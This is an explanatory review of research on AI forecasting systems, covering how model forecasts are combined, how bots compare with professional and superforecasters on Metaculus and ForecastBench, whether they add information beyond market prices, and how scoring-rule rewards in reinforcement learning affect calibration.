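In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models together can match a stronger one. They used forecasts already submitted to ForecastBench and sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group, they identified the model with the best Brier score on half the questions, then combined pairs of the other models using weights fitted on the other half.

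Peng and colleagues' most successful rule was a linear pool that multiplies each forecast by its own weight, adds the results, and caps the total at 100%. The weights can't be negative, but they don't have to add up to 1. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best single model's Brier score, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of it. Since the best pairs were picked after the results were known, the figures for all 1,121 pairs are a better guide to what a user could expect. Of these, 28% matched or beat the best single model's score, compared with 6% when the rule was a plain mean. More of the pairs, 69%, had an expected calibration error no higher than the best single model's.

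Adding more models hardly helped. With three models, the number of groups with a successful combination rose from 11 to 12, and with four or five it was 11 again.

Peng and colleagues repeated the test on nine groups that shared more than 4,000 questions. The table shows three of them, in which the same pair did best under both the linear pool and a weighted sum of log-odds.

| Best single model | Its Brier score | Weaker pair | Linear pool: total weight | Linear pool: Brier score | Log-odds pool: total weight | Log-odds pool: Brier score |
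|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.177 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large | 0.66 | 0.148 | 0.77 | 0.170 |
| Magistral Medium | 0.159 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.138 | 0.81 | 0.153 |
| o4-mini | 0.144 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.146 | 0.67 | 0.167 |

The weights suggest that some of the improvement came from lowering probabilities that both models tended to set too high. In all nine groups, the best pair's linear weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. With a total of 0.7, the rule produces 56% when both models give 80%, and 7% when both give 10%. The best single model was scored without any such correction. Peng and colleagues checked for this by recalibrating the weaker models one at a time, and concluded that recalibration alone can't generally explain the gains. Combining the two models does seem to help beyond recalibration, but the 28%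 success rate reflects both benefits.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

The models in these two studies mostly answered a standard prompt. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, developers enter complete forecasting systems, or bots, that search for news and often combine several models. Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it chose for their records on its platform. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

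The head-to-head score on each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. If the bots say 50% and the professionals say 60%, the bots score −18 if the event occurs and +22 if it doesn't. The score is the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100, and zero means that they did equally well.

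| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, which implies the interval in the last row. The two teams may be equally good, but either could also have a real advantage of several points. Scores from different seasons are not strictly comparable because the bots and questions changed. Wilson and Bash note that the early tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, with numerical and multiple-choice questions added in 2025. Even so, a change from −20 to about −1 in a year is too large to be explained by chance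 alone.

To avoid choosing the bot team with hindsight, Metaculus ranked 173 bots in spring 2026 by their total scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, and put the top ten on the team. It then compared the teams on 99 other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so they may have had slightly more recent news, but they did not see the professionals' forecasts.

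As a team, the bots had nearly caught up with the professionals, but most bots had not caught up individually. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places in a combined ranking, down from nine in spring.

A larger team of bots did much worse. In summer, the median forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, which means it gave what happened a probability about 11% lower than theirs, such as 53% where they said 60%. In spring, the top two bots together did better than the top one alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

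The main reason is probably that larger teams include weaker bots. They may also count the same approach many times. In spring, Metaculus itself ran 65 bots with the same prompt. Most used different models, but many used the same news service. A median gives each of these bots equal weight, even if its forecast adds little to the others'.

### Repeated answers, different models and different evidence

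A bot that combines forecasts may average several answers from one model, combine different models, or bring together different evidence. Each method improves a forecast in a different way.

Averaging repeated answers removes only the random variation between them. Suppose a model's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Averaging five of them improves the expected Brier score by 0.008, and averaging infinitely many would add only another 0.002. Errors that come from the model's training or from a misleading article remain, because every answer shares them. Each of Metaculus's own bots combines five answers this way, and the best of them came 18th in spring, behind bots that also used other methods. Metaculus has not measured how much the repetition contributes.

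Combining different models can also cancel errors specific to one of them. Peng and colleagues' results are the best evidence of this, although their forecasters sometimes differed in prompts and available information as well as model. The leading FutureEval bots may be less varied than you would expect from their number. In a survey of bot makers after the spring season, the ten highest-ranked respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

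Giving forecasters different evidence offers the most room for improvement, because averaging cannot supply a fact that none of them has. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, against 1.0 for the others, and that no single search provider had a consistent advantage. The link between sources and winning is only a correlation, and better developers may simply use more sources. Some companies look for evidence that their rivals lack. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the British startup Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide whom to believe.

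More evidence can make a forecast worse if a system counts the same fact twice. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that tries to prevent this within a single forecast. LEAP starts from a base rate and shows a model one piece of evidence at a time, whereas most systems present everything they have found at once and ask for a probability. For each piece, LEAP asks the model how strongly it supports each possible answer, then combines the replies with a fixed formula based on Bayes' rule. The model also labels the origin of each piece, and LEAP keeps only one from each origin.

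Suppose the base rate is 20% and an official report is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The report raises the probability to 43%. If three newspapers quote the report and a system treats them as independent evidence, its forecast rises to 87%.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with an ordinary single-prompt method on questions from the forecasting benchmark FutureX and from GAIA and BrowseComp, which test finding information online. LEAP improved most measures of accuracy and calibration across several models. Both methods had the same evidence, so the improvement came from how LEAP used it. LEAP also lets a user remove one piece of evidence and see how much the forecast changes. But it still relies on the model to recognise when pieces of evidence share an origin, which may be hard when two articles draw on the same unnamed source.

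### When to extremize AI forecasts

Extremizing makes sense only to the extent that forecasts rest on different evidence, and the forecasters' past errors can help show how much their evidence differs.

A forecaster's error is the outcome minus the forecast. ρ measures how correlated two forecasters' errors are. It is the average product of their errors divided by their average squared error, and it equals 1 if they always make the same errors. The table applies ρ to the previous section's two calibrated forecasters, who each say 80% or 20%.

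| Error correlation ρ | How often they agree | Chance of the event when both say 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (independent signals) | 68% | 94% |
| 0.78 | 80% | 88% |
| 0.89 | 90% | 83% |
| 1 (copied signal) | 100% | 80% |

Even two forecasters with independent signals have highly correlated errors, because an unlikely event surprises them both. If they are calibrated, a correlation of 0.78 therefore still justifies a good deal of extremizing, but 0.89 justifies little.

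For n forecasters, the Brier score of their mean forecast equals their average individual score multiplied by 1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ, where ρ is now the average over all pairs. On Douven's 208 questions, the 15 models scored 0.342 on average and their mean forecast scored 0.266, so ρ was about 0.76. By the same formula, adding more similar models could not have lowered the mean forecast's score below 0.26. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Matthew Aitchison and others, which found that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated and that somewhat weaker but more distinctive models can add more to a group.

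Douven's models were overconfident, and extremizing would have made that worse. Had they been calibrated, a correlation of 0.76 would have been a reason to extremize. The log-odds weights in Peng and colleagues' study are also evidence against extremizing, which requires weights that add up to more than 1. In all nine of the larger groups, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.65 and 0.85. When both models forecast 80%, these weights gave a combined forecast of between 71% and 76%.

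Without past outcomes to fit the weights to, it seems safer not to extremize forecasts from models that share a prompt and a news service. Extremizing is easier to justify when each system has proved well calibrated on its own and the systems use separate evidence, for example if one uses a paywalled dataset and the other uses local news.

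## Measuring AI forecasters against the market price they were shown

Adding an AI forecaster to a group helps most when it contributes something the other members lack. On many questions, the group can already use a prediction market's price as a free forecast. If a contract that pays $1 when an event occurs trades at 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%. Anyone can submit that number, so an AI system's score on such questions means little unless it is compared with the score the price would have received.

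### Skill relative to a price

Suppose a betting market opens in the rainy town and its traders know the weather pattern, so the price of a rain contract is 80 cents after a rainy day and 20 cents after a dry one. Someone who copies the price every morning is calibrated and has the same resolution and Brier score (0.16) as A. The copier's skill score is 0.36 against the base rate, but 1 − 0.16/0.16 = 0 against the price. B's skill score drops from 0.04 against the base rate to −0.5 against the price.

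Another measure is the forecaster's edge, which is the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, prefers this difference because the ratio is biased and unreliable in small samples. The group, which develops forecasting systems itself, also points out that ranking forecasters by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score if they all answer the same questions, since the price's score is then the same for all of them.

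A forecaster that copies the market price has an edge of zero, which serves as a baseline. In one July 2024 test, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of language model and prompt. The best combination, a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100. Of the top 15 combinations, 14 had the price in their prompts, so a high rank mostly reflected staying close to the price.

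### How ForecastBench uses market prices

That test was a round of ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Each round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Software writes the dataset questions, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average, from templates and time series. According to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), entrants have 24 hours every two weeks to submit forecasts, and a dataset question can ask about up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

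The organisers record market prices when they assemble the questions, about ten days before forecasts are due. Entrants to the main (tournament) leaderboard receive this "shown price" with each market question. A separate baseline leaderboard ranks models that get neither the price nor any tools (Bastani and colleagues).

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the organisers adjust scores for difficulty. On market questions, they measure difficulty by how wrong the market was on the day forecasts were due. Dominus, who worked through the published code, describes a calculation with four steps:

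1. For each question, subtract the squared error of the due-date price from the forecaster's squared error.
2. Average these differences over the forecaster's questions.
3. Add the due-date price's average squared error over all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026.
4. Convert the result to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √score), where higher is better.

For example, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 resolved market questions, and the due-date price scored 0.1003 on the same questions. The difference is −0.0173, and adding 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy together. The overall score is the average of the market and dataset scores.

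Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can picture a squared probability. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Someone who gives 70% to every event that occurs and 30% to every event that doesn't would get an index of 70. An index of 70 does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

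The index was first described as strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it rewards exaggeration, as in the earlier example of the weather service. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score varies less by chance. Taking the square root of that average doesn't change the entrants' ranking.

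### The claim of parity with superforecasters

A system from the company Cassi AI led the tournament leaderboard in July 2026. It splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

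None of these p-values is near the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the data don't show a difference in accuracy. This doesn't establish that the accuracy is equal, because a small sample can hide a real difference. The institute wrote that parity fits the overlapping confidence intervals better than AI superiority does, and that the ranking may change as more questions resolve. It also warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical method linking those to the AI forecasts becomes less reliable every year.

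Cassi's system and one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions alone, which no AI system had done before. The institute thinks market questions are a better test of human-like judgment, because forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and base rates. On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

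Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison within days. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and would lose business if customers thought AI forecasts were as good, but its objections can be judged on their merits. The first is that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better. The second is that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need little more than a sports database. The third is that the institute's July post did not mention copying, although the institute had earlier reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

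The first objection seems the strongest. The difficulty adjustment compares each forecaster with the market of its own time, which removes some of the unfairness of using old forecasts. But the AI systems faced a harder standard than the superforecasters did if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and an easier one if markets have become less accurate. The comparison also can't show how well superforecasters would do today in teams. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' post complained of the opposite bias, because the human entry is the median of a crowd, which usually beats the crowd's typical member. That complaint is weaker for Cassi, which also combines several forecasts.

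The objection that AI forecasters copy the market price is weaker. GPT-4.5 was one of the institute's own test models and had no access to news, so we can infer little from its behaviour about a system that searches for evidence. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but on one decision the difference between 100% and 92% changes the Brier score by only 0.0064.

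The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. The closest recent comparison is the Metaculus tournament Wilson reported on 1 December, in which the ten best bots and a team of current professionals performed almost equally well.

### The score for repeating the price

In August 2026, Dominus, a pseudonymous author, published a forum post that calculates how a forecaster would score by copying the market price it was shown. The post links to the code and explains how to recompute every figure. Submitting the due-date price would give an adjusted score of zero, which corresponds to an index of 72.26. The shown price is ten days older and therefore a little less accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the due-date price. Allowing for that difference, submitting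 the shown price would give an index of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index | Distance from the copier line |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's top system | 76.6 | +5.67 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | +4.67 |
| Due-date price | 72.3 | +1.33 |
| Shown price | 70.9 | 0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 | −2.8 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | −19.4 |

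The last two rows come from an experiment in which the organisers ran the same models on the same questions with and without the market price. The models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't shown the price. Seeing it improved their forecasts in 29 of 30 runs, but they still scored worse than the price itself. These models had no search tools, so the result doesn't apply to systems like Cassi's.

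Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Running so many tests will produce some false alarms, so Dominus applied a correction that limits their expected share of the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better.

The test used the adjusted score, which compares entrants with the due-date price, so it does not quite show that the 442 were worse than the price they were shown, as the post describes them. A perfect copy of the shown price would also fall short of that standard, by 0.0076 on average, so some of the 442 may have matched the price in their prompts. A cruder comparison with the copier line avoids this problem, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) were at or below 70.93.

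Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the due-date price without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Chance alone could produce two such results, because about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price, and around two of them would appear to have an edge even if none did. Dominus argues that the two results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

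Both should look better when compared with the shown price, which is an easier standard. Vaticinus Research compares forecasters with the price recorded when the questions were assembled. On 56 questions, it reports a Brier score of 0.087 for the superforecasters' median and 0.131 for that price.

Neither a score near the copier line nor a forecast near the price proves that a system copied. Among the top 30 entries, one anonymous system was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another on 58%. But half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and if the market price is 1%, an independent forecast will often be about 1% too. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

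### Testing for information the price lacks

An edge of zero doesn't prove that a forecaster has added nothing, either. Suppose one of the two earlier forecasters with independent signals, who each say 80% or 20%, sets the market price, and the other is an AI system. Each has a Brier score of 0.160, so the system's edge over the price is zero, the same as if it had copied the price. But averaging the two forecasts improves the score to 0.131, whereas averaging the price with a copy of itself changes nothing.

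To detect this, researchers regress outcomes on the price and the forecast together. Let b be the price, p the forecast and y the outcome. The simplest version looks for the weight w that gives b + w(p − b) the best Brier score. If E is the average over all questions, the algebra gives

w = E[(y − b)(p − b)] / E[(p − b)²],
improvement from combining = w² × E[(p − b)²],
edge of the forecast alone = (2w − 1) × E[(p − b)²].

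The weight w is positive if the forecaster tends to depart from the price in the right direction. The forecaster is more accurate than the price only if w is above one half. If w is between zero and one half, the forecaster is less accurate than the price but can still improve it when the two are combined. For the two forecasters with independent signals, w is one half. For an exact copier, p − b is always zero, so the regression can't determine w.

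Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, applied this test to a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research each question separately, a supervising agent looks up facts they disagree on, and a final step extremizes the result. On 498 questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, a difference well within what chance could produce. Without extremizing, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters' median. Extremizing would also improve that median, but Alur and colleagues report that their system stays slightly ahead when both are extremized.

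They ran the regression on the 76 market questions in that set and on MarketLiquid, a harder set of their own. MarketLiquid covers 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, and each market has forecasts at five dates.

| | ForecastBench market questions | MarketLiquid |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 76 | 1,610 |
| Brier score of the AIA system | 0.075 | 0.126 |
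| Brier score of the market price | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the AIA system (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Brier score of the combination | 0.079 | 0.106 |

The combination's score on each question uses weights fitted on the other questions, to avoid overstating its accuracy. On MarketLiquid, the system scored worse than the market price, but combining the two scored better than the price alone. Under the three formulas, a weight of 0.33 and an edge of −0.015 imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. They also imply that the combination should improve on the price's score by about 0.005, which matches the observed improvement.

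On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price to the system's forecasts did not improve them, which is weaker evidence of skill given that the system had already seen the price. When it was not shown the price, its main configuration scored 0.085 instead of 0.075. That was still better than the price's 0.097, so the system had found useful evidence of its own on these questions. The best earlier language model was shown the price in its prompt but scored 0.109, worse than the price itself.

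The outcomes were already known when Alur and colleagues ran these tests, so the system's searches could have turned up articles written after the event. They estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and found that even a pessimistic correction changed the ForecastBench score by less than 0.001. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, still casts doubt on claims of parity based on questions that had already resolved. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025 with prediction-market sites blocked. On the 64 markets that soon closed, the system scored 0.100 and the price 0.111, but the sample was too small to tell which was better. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than always forecasting 50%.

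Vaticinus Research found much less added information, using a similar test based on the logarithmic score. The test fits a model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the forecast and measures how much the average logarithmic loss falls. Adding even a useless variable reduces the loss on past data by 1/(2N) on average for N questions, so the test subtracts this amount, which is 0.002 with 250 questions and 0.01 with 50. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, language models reduced the loss by only about 0.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. For comparison, B's heavily blurred forecasts reduce the logarithmic loss by 0.020 relative to the base rate.

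In the July 2024 round, superforecasters reduced the loss by about 0.09. On the same 56 questions, the two groups differed by 0.087, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177. Some of the superforecasters' contribution may also come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as overpricing long shots, rather than from private knowledge.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly tested different kinds of systems. The Vaticinus study mainly tested the organisers' own baseline models with standard prompts, while the AIA system does extensive research. Outside teams' research systems did slightly better in the Vaticinus data, at 0.004, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers excluded a single round. Two other studies also found that evidence matters. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) gave language models relevant documents to forecast which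 words companies would mention on earnings calls, and combining their forecasts with the market price improved predictions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that searching for information generally improved accuracy on 287 questions. Several agents matched the market on the Polymarket questions, but that doesn't establish whether their forecasts contained information missing from the market price.

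These regressions are better suited to groups of forecasters than to individuals. Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half at random and ranked the models on each half. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.87 when models were ranked by Brier score, but only 0.22 when they were ranked by their forecast's weight in a regression, so a leaderboard based on these weights would be mostly noise.

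### Splitting the edge into calibration and resolution

The regression tests whether a forecaster would improve the price, but someone who wants to replace the price needs to know where the forecaster's own edge comes from. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, obtain this by applying the Murphy decomposition to the forecaster and the price on the same questions. The uncertainty term is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

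edge = (forecaster's resolution − price's resolution)
+ (price's calibration error − forecaster's calibration error).

Suppose traders in the rainy town were as vague as B, so that the price was always 60 or 40 cents. D would have an edge of 0.04 over this price, gaining 0.08 from better resolution and losing 0.04 through calibration error. Recalibrating D's forecasts would double the edge to 0.08.

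Foresight Arena is a benchmark in which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions and a public blockchain records their answers. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had no live results when they wrote the paper, so they illustrated the method with simulated agents that each made about 350 forecasts. They named the agents after real models, but their results are not measurements of those models.

| Simulated agent | From resolution | From calibration | Edge over the price |
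|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts events better than the market | +0.007 | −0.003 | +0.005 |
| Is better calibrated than the market | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Follows the price with added noise | −0.010 | +0.002 | −0.008 |

The parts don't add up exactly because the numbers are rounded and the method groups forecasts into bins. The third agent had a lower calibration error than the market but scored worse overall, because the noise made its forecasts less informative.

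Even after 350 forecasts, neither of the two positive edges was statistically significant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that 350 forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02, and that the same chance of detecting an edge of 0.01 requires 1,392. They assume that events are evenly balanced and that the agent typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points. An agent that differed by that much and whose probabilities were always exactly right would have an expected edge of 0.15², or 0.0225, so an edge of 0.02 is already ambitious.

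Trading profits are an imperfect test of an edge over the market because they also depend on timing, the size of the bets and appetite for risk. Hindustan Times reported that the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on the betting site Kalshi, and that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, though the second case made the news because it was so unusual. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day trial in which six leading models traded with real money. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Differences in forecasting skill alone can hardly explain that gap.

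### Why copying scores 70.93 in one study and 81.5 in another

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, also scored the market price on ForecastBench questions and reported a Brier Index of 81.5. This number isn't directly comparable to the superforecasters' published 75.6, because the two come from different questions and different scales, so the gap doesn't show that the superforecasters would have done better to copy the market.

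Murphy used 200 market questions from two rounds in late 2025, all resolved by the time of the study. The market's index of 81.5 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.034, so its price was rarely far wrong on these questions. Murphy calculated the index directly from the Brier score, without adjusting for question difficulty. The next table gives the market price's index for each of the other studies, calculated the same way.

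| Study | Questions | Brier score of the price | Unadjusted Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | MarketLiquid | 0.111 | 66.7 |
| Alur and colleagues | 76 from ForecastBench, July 2024 | 0.097 | 68.9 |
| Dominus | 3,175 from ForecastBench, 2024–2026 | 0.084 | 71.0 |
| Vaticinus Research | 256 from ForecastBench, July 2024 | 0.069 | 73.7 |
| Murphy | 200 from ForecastBench, late 2025 | 0.034 | 81.5 |

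The market price is used as the forecast in the same way in every row, yet its index varies by 15 points. Even the two samples from July 2024 differ by almost five points.

The official index also changes over time because its third step adds the market's average error over all questions so far. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. As a result, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though their forecasts were two years old and their edge over the market had not changed. The line for copying the due-date price also fell, from 76.3 to 72.3.

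A fair comparison therefore needs the same questions, scale and date. On Murphy's questions, Murphy's system had an index of 83.8, 2.3 points above the price, and an entry from Cassi had 82.0. Murphy's lead over the price on market questions was not statistically significant. Murphy's system significantly beat a simple baseline overall, but most of that lead came from the dataset questions, where the baseline used base rates.

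## Training AI forecasters with scoring rules

Most leading AI forecasting systems rely on general-purpose language models, but since 2025 several groups have trained models specifically to forecast, by scoring them on events that have already resolved. If the scoring rule is proper, a model should do best by giving the probability it actually assigns to the event. But it can also improve its score without any evidence about the event, by learning how often such questions resolve as yes or by becoming less confident.

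### From a resolved question to a reward

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) freeze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generate yes-or-no questions about later events. During training, the forecasting model is given only news from before the cutoff. A separate model, which is given later news but not the forecasts, determines what happened. All the events resolved after the forecasting model's original training data ended, so it could not have memorized the outcomes.

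In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. Each answer receives a score based on the outcome. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of all the answers to that question. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

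Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the model's four answers are 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The table shows each answer's advantage under the Brier score, with the score's sign reversed so that higher is better.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event occurs | Advantage if it doesn't | Expected advantage | Expected advantage after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.205 | +0.095 | +0.005 | +0.42 |
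| 30% | −0.055 | +0.045 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 40% | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 50% | +0.185 | −0.115 | −0.025 | −0.64 |

Training reinforces the 50% forecast most if the event occurs and the 20% forecast most if it doesn't. The honest forecast scores best only on average over many such events, and by a small margin, so this kind of training needs many questions.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 questions using the logarithmic score. They tested it on 293 questions from Metaculus and 500 they had generated.

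| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Expected calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Expected calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

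The trained model beat a model seven times its size. But the untrained model had barely beaten a constant forecast of 50%, and much of its problem was poor calibration. Squaring its expected calibration error gives a rough minimum for the calibration error in the Murphy decomposition, which is 0.047 on the Metaculus questions. Perfectly recalibrating the untrained model could therefore have achieved about 0.047 or more of the 0.068 improvement. The same calculation gives about two thirds of the improvement on the generated questions.

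### How training can disturb a proper rule

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. As the last column of the first table shows, the 20% forecast then receives the most reinforcement, although the true chance is 30%. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.146 if the event occurs and 0.079 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the penalty for a low forecast by about 7 if the event occurs, but multiplies the reward for a low forecast by about 13 if it doesn't.

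Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out which probability the training then favours. If q is the true chance, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the two standard deviations, the target is approximately

(q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀),

which is 19% in the example. The error grows as the model adapts. Once its forecasts all lie close to 30%, the target is about 16%, and once they lie close to 16%, it is about 8%.

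Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already shown what this does to forecasts of yes-or-no events. They simulated 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. A model trained with the division ended up forecasting 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it, much as D forecasts rain. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for a model trained without the division. Both models were on the right side of 50% equally often, so checking only that would have missed the problem.

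The effect also appears with real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Polymarket questions. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without it. However, the model trained without the division sometimes wrote gibberish or switched into Chinese until the researchers added penalties for this. Ye and colleagues found that the division mainly harmed calibration and left resolution largely unchanged, which suggests that recalibration could repair much of the damage.

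Many versions of GRPO also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. This helps to keep training stable, but it changes the incentive. If the starting model forecasts 50% and the evidence supports 80%, the model may earn the most reward with a forecast somewhere in between. But a light penalty may do little harm. Bereket and Leskovec used one when training a model to predict the results of gene experiments, and without the division the model's expected calibration error was only 0.036.

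### Five proper rules as rewards

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, published in August 2026, leaves out both the division and the penalty so that the reward depends only on the scoring rule. Satopää, Tetlock and their coauthors trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times, each with a different strictly proper rule. The training set had 7,076 questions about news events, and the model answered each one eight times. They then tested each version on 965 other questions.

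Three of the five rules were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The other two come from a family that lets the designer choose how much weight to give each cut-off, meaning a probability at which a user's best action changes. Beta(2,8) puts 98% of its weight on cut-offs below 50%. Beta(8,8) puts about 97% between 25% and 75%, so it hardly rewards precision about unlikely events. The Brier score penalizes saying 15% when the true chance is 5% as much as saying 55% when it is 45%, while Beta(8,8) penalizes the second error about 300 times as much as the first.

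In the test set, 28.5% of the events occurred. A forecaster who always said 28.5% would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715, or 0.204. The last column shows by how much each model beat that score.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Expected calibration error | Margin over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.018 |
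| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.039 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.031 |

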